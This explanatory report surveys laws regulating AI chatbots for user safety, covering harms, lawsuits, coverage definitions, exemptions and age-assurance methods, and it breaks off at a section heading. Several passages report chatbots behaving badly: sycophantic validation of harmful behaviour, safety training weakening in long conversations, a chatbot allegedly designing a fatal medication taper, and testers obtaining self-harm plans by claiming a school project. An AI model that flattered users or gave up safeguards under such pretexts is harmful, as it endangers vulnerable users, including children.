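# Regulating deployed AI products for user safety: duties, audits, enforcement and evidence

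## The harms, the laws so far and the choices a lawmaker faces

User-safety law for AI products requires companies to protect the people who use their AI systems once those systems are on the market. Most of it concerns chatbots, which are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language. Separate rules on the most powerful AI models are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack on a power grid, and rules on employers or banks that use AI protect the applicants they assess with it.

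The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes a product available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. Many of the newest laws apply only to operators of companion chatbots. California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with human-like, adaptive responses that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because this definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as friends or partners.

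### What can go wrong

Suicide and self-harm are the harms on which legislators agree most. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve US states. All twelve require the product to follow set steps, called a crisis protocol, when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm. Ten also protect minors, generally including measures against sexually explicit content.

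Other harms get less attention in statutes. A chatbot can reinforce a user's delusion by agreeing with it. Forty-two state attorneys general raised this in a letter to several large developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Chatbots can also give bad medical advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule she used to taper off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. Users can lose money when a companion chatbot asks for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Emotional dependence, where a user relies on the chatbot in place of other people, is the hardest harm to define because the same comfort may help one person and isolate another.

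Some laws also cover harm that a user does to someone else. Adam's Law, the California statute on children and companion chatbots, requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026).

Two deaths did much to prompt these laws. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship and had failed to protect him when he spoke of suicide. AlgeriaTech (2026) reported that the companies settled this and several similar suits in January 2026. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether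 the product caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that over thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

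OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. BAM Law's *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* reports that the company points to risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT and says the product directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

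The death, the lawsuit and the product changes OpenAI later announced are on record. Whether the chatbot caused the death is disputed, and a single case can rarely settle that, because nobody can observe what the boy would have done without the chatbot. The figure of 100 referrals matters for lawmakers even if the chatbot did not cause the death. If that figure is right, the conversations continued despite the referral messages, which is a reason to doubt that a hotline number is enough.

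Evidence comes from product tests as well as lawsuits. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. Fortune reports that the chatbot typically gave a warning, then supplied detailed and personalised plans once the researchers said the material was for a presentation or school project. This shows what the product would do in 2025 when users made excuses like these, but not how often real children do so.

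### How many people, and why the products fail

Data on use is limited. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 72 percent of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) repeats that figure. It includes anyone who has ever tried one, so the share who rely on a companion must be smaller. The best figure on distress is OpenAI's own estimate, from October 2025, that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

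Neither number shows that chatbots make people worse. People in distress talk to whatever is available, and some find it helps. The Future of Privacy Forum also cites a Stanford study in which 3 percent of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. A rule that drives such users away would deprive them of that help.

Models learn to flatter users because of how companies train them. A model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. People then rate its answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this adjustment rewards agreement as well as helpfulness, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of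 accuracy or the users' interests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a study in which Stanford computer scientists found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often, on average, than human answers did. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left participants less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. Users also came to trust such models more and to want to use them again, which gives operators a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

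Safety training can also weaken over a long conversation. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. In a short exchange the training usually works, and the model offers a hotline when a user mentions suicide. After hundreds of messages, the next reply is more likely to match the conversation's existing tone and premises, and the training has less effect. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Features that carry memories from one conversation into the next can prolong the problem. A test with one question and one answer will miss this failure. Adam's Law mentions the "risk of degradation" of child safety measures and names limits on multi-turn conversations as one possible control.

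### The laws so far

Lawmakers have responded quickly, mostly in the American states. In order of date, the main laws are these:

- **February 2024.** The European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply in full; it makes the largest online platforms and search engines assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' wellbeing, and it reaches a chatbot only where the chatbot counts as, or forms part of, an online service of a kind that the Act covers.
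- **February 2025.** The first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect, including one on systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- **July 2025.** The child-safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect; as Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, and misses some that only talk to one person.
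- **5 November 2025.** New York's companion law came into force and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) explains, it requires operators to remind users of every age that they are talking to a machine and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
- **December 2025.** China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services, under which providers would have to step in when users show signs of suicide or dependence.
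- **1 January 2026.** California's SB 243 came into force, with a crisis protocol for all users and extra duties where the operator knows that a user is a minor.
- **March 2026.** Australian industry codes began to require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children.
- **During 2026.** Ten more states passed companion or chatbot laws, which brought the total to twelve by July in the count that LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, gives for the privacy association IAPP.
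- **10 September 2026.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Adam's Law (SB 1119), which replaces SB 243's provisions on minors with a much longer set of duties, most of them due to start on 1 July 2027.
- **28 October 2026.** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, which from 1 January 2027 bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion feature for minors.

The count of twelve depends on how one defines a chatbot safety law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) includes Utah, Maine and New Hampshire among the states that enacted chatbot-specific laws in 2025, but none of the three is on the list that Tobey and colleagues compared. More laws may follow, since the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states for the year.

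The 2025 laws mostly required operators to disclose that the user was talking to a machine and to have a plan for responding to suicidal users. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy (2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*) that with New York's second law, states have begun to regulate how chatbots are designed to behave.

### Three distinctions

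A lawmaker can impose duties on operators before launch or make them liable after harm occurs. Adam's Law requires operators to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new chatbot to Californians. In it, the operator documents how its product could harm users and what it did to address those harms. The Raines' suit seeks liability after harm, under product liability and negligence doctrines that long predate chatbots. So do the suits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

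A major advantage of liability is that it can cover harms that lawmakers did not foresee. But it applies only after someone is hurt, cases take years, and a family must prove causation largely from records that the company holds. Rules before launch protect people who would never sue, but they reflect one year's understanding of a product that changes every few months, and a careless operator can satisfy them on paper. A legislature can use both. Adam's Law leaves an operator's duties under other laws in place, and a risk assessment that names a danger could later help a plaintiff show that the operator knew of it.

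The next choice is between a duty of care and a list of features. A duty of care is a general legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It can apply to new products, but operators learn exactly what it requires only when a court or regulator decides a case. With a list (no flattery, a break reminder, a hotline), engineers know what to build, but there are gaps wherever the drafters did not think ahead. An earlier draft of California's Adam's Law contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The enacted text instead relies on listed duties, with one broader requirement that operators reasonably mitigate the risks their own assessments identify. An operator that assesses its product less thoroughly may therefore have fewer risks to mitigate, unless somebody checks the assessment.

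Lists do not guarantee certainty either. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. Gluck told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

Duties also differ in whether they govern outputs, processes or results. An output duty covers what the chatbot says, and an investigator can check it against transcripts. A process duty covers what the company does, such as running tests or keeping a crisis protocol, and produces documents. A result duty covers what happens to users, so the operator is responsible for injuries even if its paperwork is good. Process duties are the easiest to verify but the least directly tied to users' safety. The public cares about results, but they are the hardest to measure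 or to trace to one product.

Output duties pose a particular problem for language models, which can produce almost any sentence with some small probability. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom vetoed the bill and warned that it could unintentionally amount to a total ban. Adam's Law instead calls for "reasonable measures" to prevent listed outputs, which makes the output duty partly a process duty. Connecticut's law is closer to AB 1064. It forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if an operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of specified harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues.

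### The decisions in order

Early answers constrain later ones. A law that protects only minors, for instance, needs some way of finding them. A drafter therefore has to settle roughly the following, in this order:

1. Which products and companies does the law cover?
2. How must an operator establish whether a user is a minor, and what happens when it cannot tell?
3. What must the product disclose, and what limits apply to time, memory and emotional manipulation?
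4. What must it do when a user is in crisis?
5. What must the operator assess and test, and which updates trigger a new assessment?
6. Who audits the operator, how often, and with what access?
7. Which incidents and data must operators report, and who may see them?
8. Who enforces the law, with what penalties, and can injured people sue?
9. How does the law stay within constitutional limits and fit with federal and other state law?
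10. What evidence would show that harm has fallen?

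## Deciding which products and companies are covered

The same language model can run a virtual girlfriend, a maths tutor and a shoe shop's customer service chatbot. A lawmaker who wants to regulate the virtual girlfriend but not the shoe shop's chatbot needs a definition that separates them. Legislatures have tried basing such definitions on what a product can do, what its maker intended it for, what technology it uses and how many people use it.

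### Four kinds of definition

California's definition depends on capability. The central phrase in the statute, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* reproduces, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The word "including" comes next, followed by human-like features and the ability to keep up a relationship from one conversation to another. It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot must have that ability or whether it is only one way of meeting social needs. The section has three exemptions:

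- a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- a video game bot that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker that does not sustain a relationship or produce outputs likely to stir the user's emotions.

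Adam's Law uses the same definition. Its chaptered text, available as GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also excludes colleges and universities that offer a chatbot only in educational settings, and employers that offer one only to their own staff.

A capability test covers the products people turn to for company, whatever the operator calls them. A law limited to apps sold as companions would have missed Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT, which he began using for schoolwork. But almost any fluent chatbot can comfort a lonely person, and the statute does not specify how much comfort is enough for a product to be covered.

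A definition based on marketing would be easy to apply, since a regulator could read the advertisements, but an operator could escape it by relabelling its companion as an assistant. New York's 2025 law and Hawaii's SB 3001 use definitions that are harder to escape, based on what the operator designed the product to do. The conference draft of the Hawaiian bill, Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The draft joins these with "and", so an operator could argue that a product which never asks unprompted questions is not covered. Similarly, the Future of Privacy Forum considers California's definition slightly broader than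 New York's 2025 one because California's does not mention memory or unsolicited prompts.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines its coverage by technology. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface, in writing or sound, that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That describes nearly every modern chatbot, so the law's limits come mainly from its exemptions. A product is exempt if the operator offers it solely for customer service or information about a business's products, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". Both exemptions apply only if the product "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Systems that businesses use internally are exempt without that condition.

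The European Union also considers size. Its Digital Services Act sorts services by type, then places heavier duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to face these duties, according to AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that can search the web as well as converse, according to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

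It is not settled how much of ChatGPT falls under the strictest platform rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search function at 159.1 million EU users, which is only part of its user base because most conversations need no web search. They compare Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also suggest that the rest of ChatGPT could be covered, because the Act requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", which may include the chat function. If that argument fails, those rules will apply to ChatGPT's web searches but not to the long private conversations behind most of the lawsuits.

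A size threshold makes sense where a duty has a high fixed cost, such as a full risk study, and where harm grows with the number of users. It works badly for companion apps, where a small number of users may spend hours a day. The EU's approach has another gap, because a companion app that neither searches the web nor lets users publish to one another may not count as a search engine or a platform, however popular it becomes. California relies less on size. It exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from the audits in Adam's Law until 2032, but not from the law's other duties.

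### The same products under two laws

The table applies the California definition and New York's S9051B to four products. Courts have not settled the harder cases, so several entries are interpretations of the wording.

| Product | California | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant | Probably covered | Covered, since it can answer on any topic |
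| Homework tutor | Depends on its personality and memory | Covered, unless it counts as research or technical assistance and cannot answer off-topic |
| Shop's help bot | Exempt if used only for customer service | Exempt only if it cannot answer off-topic |

Eichen and Leong expected California's definition to cover some general assistants, because a product such as ChatGPT can hold a friendly conversation for weeks. The productivity exemption is unlikely to exclude these assistants, since people also use them for much else. New York's wording is clearer on this point, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), published two days after the signing, found no ruling or regulation that applied the law to a specific product.

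The homework tutor is harder to classify. A program that marks algebra and keeps no memory of the pupil probably doesn't meet a user's social needs, which is California's test. If the company gives it a name, a cheerful personality and a memory of the pupil's week, it starts to look like a companion. The education exclusion in Adam's Law doesn't cover a school that offers such a tutor, because it applies only to colleges and universities.

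In New York, an AI tutor's manner does not affect whether the law covers it. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools and had no exemption for education. The Council also feared that even "I think you did a great job on that answer" would count as a forbidden personal opinion. The enacted law has no education exemption either. The features it bans for minors include outputs implying that the chatbot has a professional relationship or "an authority figure role with the user", so a program that introduces itself to a child as her teacher may break the law.

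This criticism is partly right. The enacted definition kept the breadth the Council objected to, but the legislature dropped a ban on chatbots using first-person pronouns such as "I". Coverage is also less of a burden than the Council's memo implies. New York prohibits only listed features, so a tutoring chatbot without them can serve children without checking anyone's age. It is hard for an operator to ensure that none of these features ever appears, though, since the law applies to outputs "at any point" in a conversation.

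Suppose a customer tells the shoe shop's help bot that she is lonely. In California the shop would argue that it uses the bot only for customer service, whatever customers type into it. In New York the shop would lose the exemption if the bot offered sympathy and asked about her day, but would keep it if the bot could only answer that it helps with orders and returns. This gives shops a reason to build narrow bots, and an investigator can check compliance by typing a few off-topic questions. But "unable" is a strict standard for a language model, since a persistent user can often get it to depart from its instructions. New York's attorney general can make rules under the law and could use them to explain how much resistance is enough.

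### Apps built on another company's model

Many companies that sell chatbots pay to use another company's model instead of training their own. When a user types a message, the app sends it to the model maker's computers with standing instructions about the chatbot's character and limits, then displays the reply. The reply therefore depends on both how the model maker trained the model and how the app maker set it up.

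Adam's Law places its duties on the app maker, because it defines an operator as whoever "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". A company that builds a model and also runs its own chatbot on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is the operator of that chatbot. It is not obviously the operator of every other app that uses its model. Under Hawaii's draft, a model's developer is explicitly not liable for violations by a companion that a third party built. App stores and search engines that only provide access to a companion are not operators either.

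The Business Council complained that an earlier New York bill defined "responsible party" to include model developers and cloud providers with no relationship to the user. The enacted law has a narrower definition, which covers an operator or an individual who controls an operator's compliance with the law. The term appears nowhere else in the act, so the definition seems to have no effect. The law does cover other companies in a corporate group, since "operator" includes affiliates and owners that provide the chatbot. Courts can also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid responsibility.

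Regulators have good reasons to start with the app maker. It decides whether to admit children, what personality the chatbot has, what the chatbot remembers and when a session ends. It can also filter both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The model maker may not know that the user is 13, or that the app has told the model to act as a jealous boyfriend.

But the app maker cannot inspect or repair the model's training, where sycophancy begins. It may not know which safety tests the model maker ran, or whether those tests covered conversations of several hundred messages. It also may not control when the model changes. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before an operator releases a "substantial modification", defined as an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. If the model maker retrains the model, the app's behaviour could change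 that much even if the app maker hasn't changed its own code.

Contracts can fill some of this gap. An app maker can ask for test results, advance notice of changes, and the right to keep using an older version while it runs its own tests, but a small company has little leverage to get these terms. A legislature could instead require model makers to provide them to every operator that builds on their models, though neither Adam's Law nor S9051B does so. People may still be able to sue the model maker under ordinary product liability and negligence law. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, found that AI documentation and risk-management plans mostly do not address the difference between developing a model and deploying it, which suggests that many companies have not settled how to divide the work among themselves.

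### The fight over exemptions

In March 2026 the news site Transformer compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but every bill except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed within another service. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that this could exempt companies such as Meta and Google, which put chatbots inside products that people already use.

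Google supported the bills containing the exemptions in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but the evidence does not show that it wrote the exemptions. Its representative suggested changes to the Hawaiian text at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Transformer that supplying full bill texts is a familiar lobbying method. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill and described Google as "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its part in the exemptions.

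Two other trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Entertainment Software Association, opposed a later version of the Hawaiian bill outright in their testimony. A Hawaii State Legislature committee report lists Google and the Transparency Coalition, a safety group, among that version's supporters.

NetChoice, an allied trade association, argued that the exemptions were too vague to be useful. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Hawaii SB 3001* (2026) objected to the exemptions for services on "a narrow and discrete topic" and for services "primarily designed for commercial use". NetChoice argued that a company serving both consumers and businesses with the same model could not tell whether it was exempt, so it would comply in full to be safe, and that this cost would fall hardest on start-ups. The American Innovators Network made a similar case about Adam's Law,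 according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1119* analysis.

The cost argument is plausible, since a company with ten employees needs roughly the same legal advice as one with ten thousand, but the evidence for it is limited. NetChoice did not estimate what compliance would cost a small operator. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from five business groups, reported that companies had spent millions of dollars on audits under European laws such as the Digital Services Act. That Act requires audits only for services with at least 45 million users, so the figure is weak evidence of what start-ups would spend. Concern for small firms supports a revenue threshold or simpler paperwork, but not an exemption for chatbots inside larger services, because the companies that own such services are mostly not small. That exemption would let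 Google and Meta avoid duties that a start-up with a stand-alone app would still have.

Critics add that this kind of exemption leaves out some of the products children use most. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that the bills would be "cementing the status quo", because legislators would believe they had solved the problem. In Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a campaigner who testified against Colorado's bill called it "worse than doing nothing". The advocacy group Blue Rising also opposed the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's hearing record (2026).

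Whether a weak law blocks a better one depends on whether the legislature returns to the subject. California passed SB 243 in 2025 and replaced the law's provisions on minors within a year. But California is only one state, and its legislature is unusually active. A company that has built its systems around a mild law also has a reason to defend it.

The Hawaii and Colorado bills ended differently. Hawaii's conference draft contains neither of the exemptions that NetChoice criticised, but its three-part design test may still leave out a general assistant inside a search page. A narrow definition can exclude products as an exemption does, and attract less notice. Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263 on 29 May 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fox and Shah (2026), in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, expect those exemptions to matter a great deal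 under the Colorado law.

In California, lobbying changed the wording more than the list of products covered. The Chamber asked legislators in a letter to define privacy harm and discrimination by reference to existing state and federal law, and the enacted text defines them that way. The Chamber also objected that a bill on children's safety used the word "users" in ways that could create duties to adults. The final version defines covered harms as those caused by a child's use. In New York, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* records the Business Council's objections to the bill's scope and support from Common Sense Media. The broad definition survived.

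### Which duties protect adults

Most of the new duties protect only users under 18, although adults also come to harm. The woman whose parents sued OpenAI over her epilepsy medication was an adult, and the eight states that sued the company in October 2026 accused it of deceiving adults as well as hurting children, Levy reports.

California gives adults two protections, both retained from SB 243. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and it must maintain and publish a crisis protocol. The reminders and crisis referrals in New York's 2025 law also apply to users in general, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Hawaii's draft has similar protections. It also forbids operators to have a companion present itself as designed to provide professional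 mental health care, and requires them to take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from encouraging any user to seriously injure someone else.

Adam's Law adds little protection for adults, and none of it is guaranteed. An operator that bars children must determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it does not need a risk assessment or an audit. An adults-only companion app can therefore avoid most of the law. However, an operator that chooses not to determine ages must give every user the protections meant for children. Similarly, New York's S9051B prohibits operators from offering the banned features to anyone whose age they have not checked, including adults.

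The changeover in California may also leave children with only the adult protections for six months. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's provisions on known minors and sets no delayed date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy, so the deletion would apply from 1 January 2027. The replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027.

China's draft rules of December 2025 are much broader. They apply to services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, and the duty to step in when a user shows signs of dependence has no upper age limit. To protect older people, providers would also have to encourage them to name an emergency contact and could not offer them a simulation of a relative.

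To protect adults in this way, a provider would have to monitor their private conversations for signs of dependence. Many adults would object to that, and some would object to a company deciding that their attachment to a chatbot is unhealthy. Disclosure and crisis referrals are much less intrusive, which helps explain why American states require them for all users but ban flattery or simulated romance only for minors.

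## Establishing which users are minors

Most chatbot operators know little about a user beyond an email address and a self-reported birth date. A law that protects only minors therefore has to specify when an operator must treat a user as a minor and which methods of age assurance are good enough. Age assurance means any method of establishing whether a user is a minor, including self-declaration, age estimation and identity documents.

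### What triggers the duties

California's SB 243 imposes extra duties, such as break reminders, only when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the statute does not specify when an operator has such knowledge.

An actual-knowledge rule rewards companies for not asking users their age. Suppose two companies run identical companion apps, each with 10,000 users under 18. The first asks for a birth date, and 6,000 of the minors answer honestly. It has to protect those 6,000, and they can sue if it fails. The second never asks, so it knows of almost no minors and has almost no duties to the 10,000 who use its app. Its app is cheaper to run, and teenagers who dislike restrictions may prefer it.

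Legislatures can reduce this advantage by treating what an operator should have realised as something it knew. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, most AI companion laws protect minors when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. A user who keeps asking for help with eighth-grade homework gives the operator such a reason. But companies can still argue about which clues count, and they have little incentive to look for them.

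Adam's Law drops the knowledge test, so an operator that does not determine users' ages must protect all users. Under section 21811 of the chaptered text on GovBuddy, an operator that does determine ages first uses a signal from the user's device or app store. If that fails, the operator relies on the age determination that California's law on addictive social media feeds requires from January 2027.

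Applying the children's protections to every user would be unattractive for the operator of a general assistant, because adults would also get the default settings that turn off memory between conversations and limit chatting to two hours a day. The operator could not change those settings without actual knowledge that the user was an adult. Section 21811 has no delayed start date, so the duty to choose appears to begin on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the protections.

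New York's S9051B treats unchecked users as minors by setting two conditions for offering the features it bans. The operator must not know that the user is a minor, and it must have used a permitted method to determine that the user is not one. An operator that never asks fails the second condition. Until the attorney general makes rules, the New York State Senate text sets interim standards:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention.
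- A user's own word counts only if the user claims to be a minor.
- Operators must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

The Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version combined two conflicting standards, actual knowledge and a universal age check. Adults do have to pass a check to use the restricted features, but the two standards can work together. If a child passes the check and later tells the company her real age, the actual-knowledge standard still protects her.

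### Five methods and their errors

**Self-declaration** relies on users to enter a birth date or tick a box, and a child can evade it by typing a different year. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported in 2024 that 22 percent of eight- to 17-year-olds claimed to be adults on social media. New York's one-way rule makes sense because teenagers have an obvious motive to claim to be 18, while few adults have a motive to claim to be 15.

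Some companion apps have not even asked users their age. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or partner, had no age check, although its maker said that it excluded minors. The sign-up form asked for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users who said in conversation that they were underage. When the authority fined the company €5 million in 2025, it found that the age check Replika had since added was still deficient.

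**An age signal from the device or app store** means users don't have to enter their age in each app. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as passed in 2025, whoever sets up a device enters the user's age or birth date. The operating system converts it into one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), and an app requests the bracket when the user downloads and launches it.

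The app receives only an age bracket, which is good for privacy. But the Act does not require anyone to check the original entry, so the signal is still a declaration, made once and often by a parent. A child can get an adult signal by using a parent's tablet or by setting up a device with a false birth date. The law takes effect in January 2027, so there are no error rates from its operation yet.

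**Estimation from a face** requires a photo or short video. Software trained on pictures of people of known ages estimates the user's age, and the operator compares the estimate with a threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software on millions of government photographs. Its report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated to August 2025) found average errors of about 2 to 3 years for the better programs on people aged 18 to 24. One program's average error was 2.8 years on police mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Accuracy also varied with sex, region of birth and image quality.

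An error of two years matters a great deal at 17, so operators often set the threshold well above 18. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove their age in another way. NIST counts a false positive when the software wrongly places an underage person above the threshold. Biometric Update reported that false positive rates on one set of photographs ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 percent in May 2024. By May 2026 the lowest was 1.7 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A different program wrongly failed 6.0 percent of women who were old enough, the lowest rate yet for women, and 12.8 percent of such men. Biometric Update does not give the threshold for these failure rates, so they cannot be compared with the 1.7 percent.

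NIST's figures do not cover people who try to fool the camera, because its tests exclude disguises and cosmetics. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) examined this problem with children under 13. One model correctly classified 84.9 percent of them as under 13 before any change and 53.3 percent after the most effective one. Three other changes lowered its accuracy by between 3 and 9 percentage points. The threshold was 13, so the result does not show how many 16-year-olds could pass as adults, but it gives reason to doubt error rates measured on cooperative subjects.

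**Prediction from behaviour** is OpenAI's main method. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model based on how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to its teen version. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

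OpenAI's launch statement gave no error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

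For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. No account switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The test accounts lacked the months of ordinary use that the model may need, so the results do not show how often it misses real teenagers. Under a law based on actual knowledge, lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI "knew" what a user had told its chatbot.

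Adults mistaken for minors are easier to notice than minors mistaken for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults complained about being put in teen mode, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has little reason to complain. A company that tunes its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to misclassify more minors as adults.

**Identity documents** are the most reliable of the five. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and often takes a selfie to match against it. Alternatively, a bank or government agency that already knows the user can confirm their age. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) rate the assurance from both approaches as high, and that from face estimation as low to medium. They do not give an error rate for documents. A child can borrow a parent's document,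 use a fake or log in to an adult's verified account.

Document checks also exclude people who have no identity documents. In Germany, for example, the law does not require anyone under 16 to have one. A service that only needs to confirm which users are adults can treat everyone else as a minor, but adults without documents then get the children's version.

### What 95 percent accuracy means

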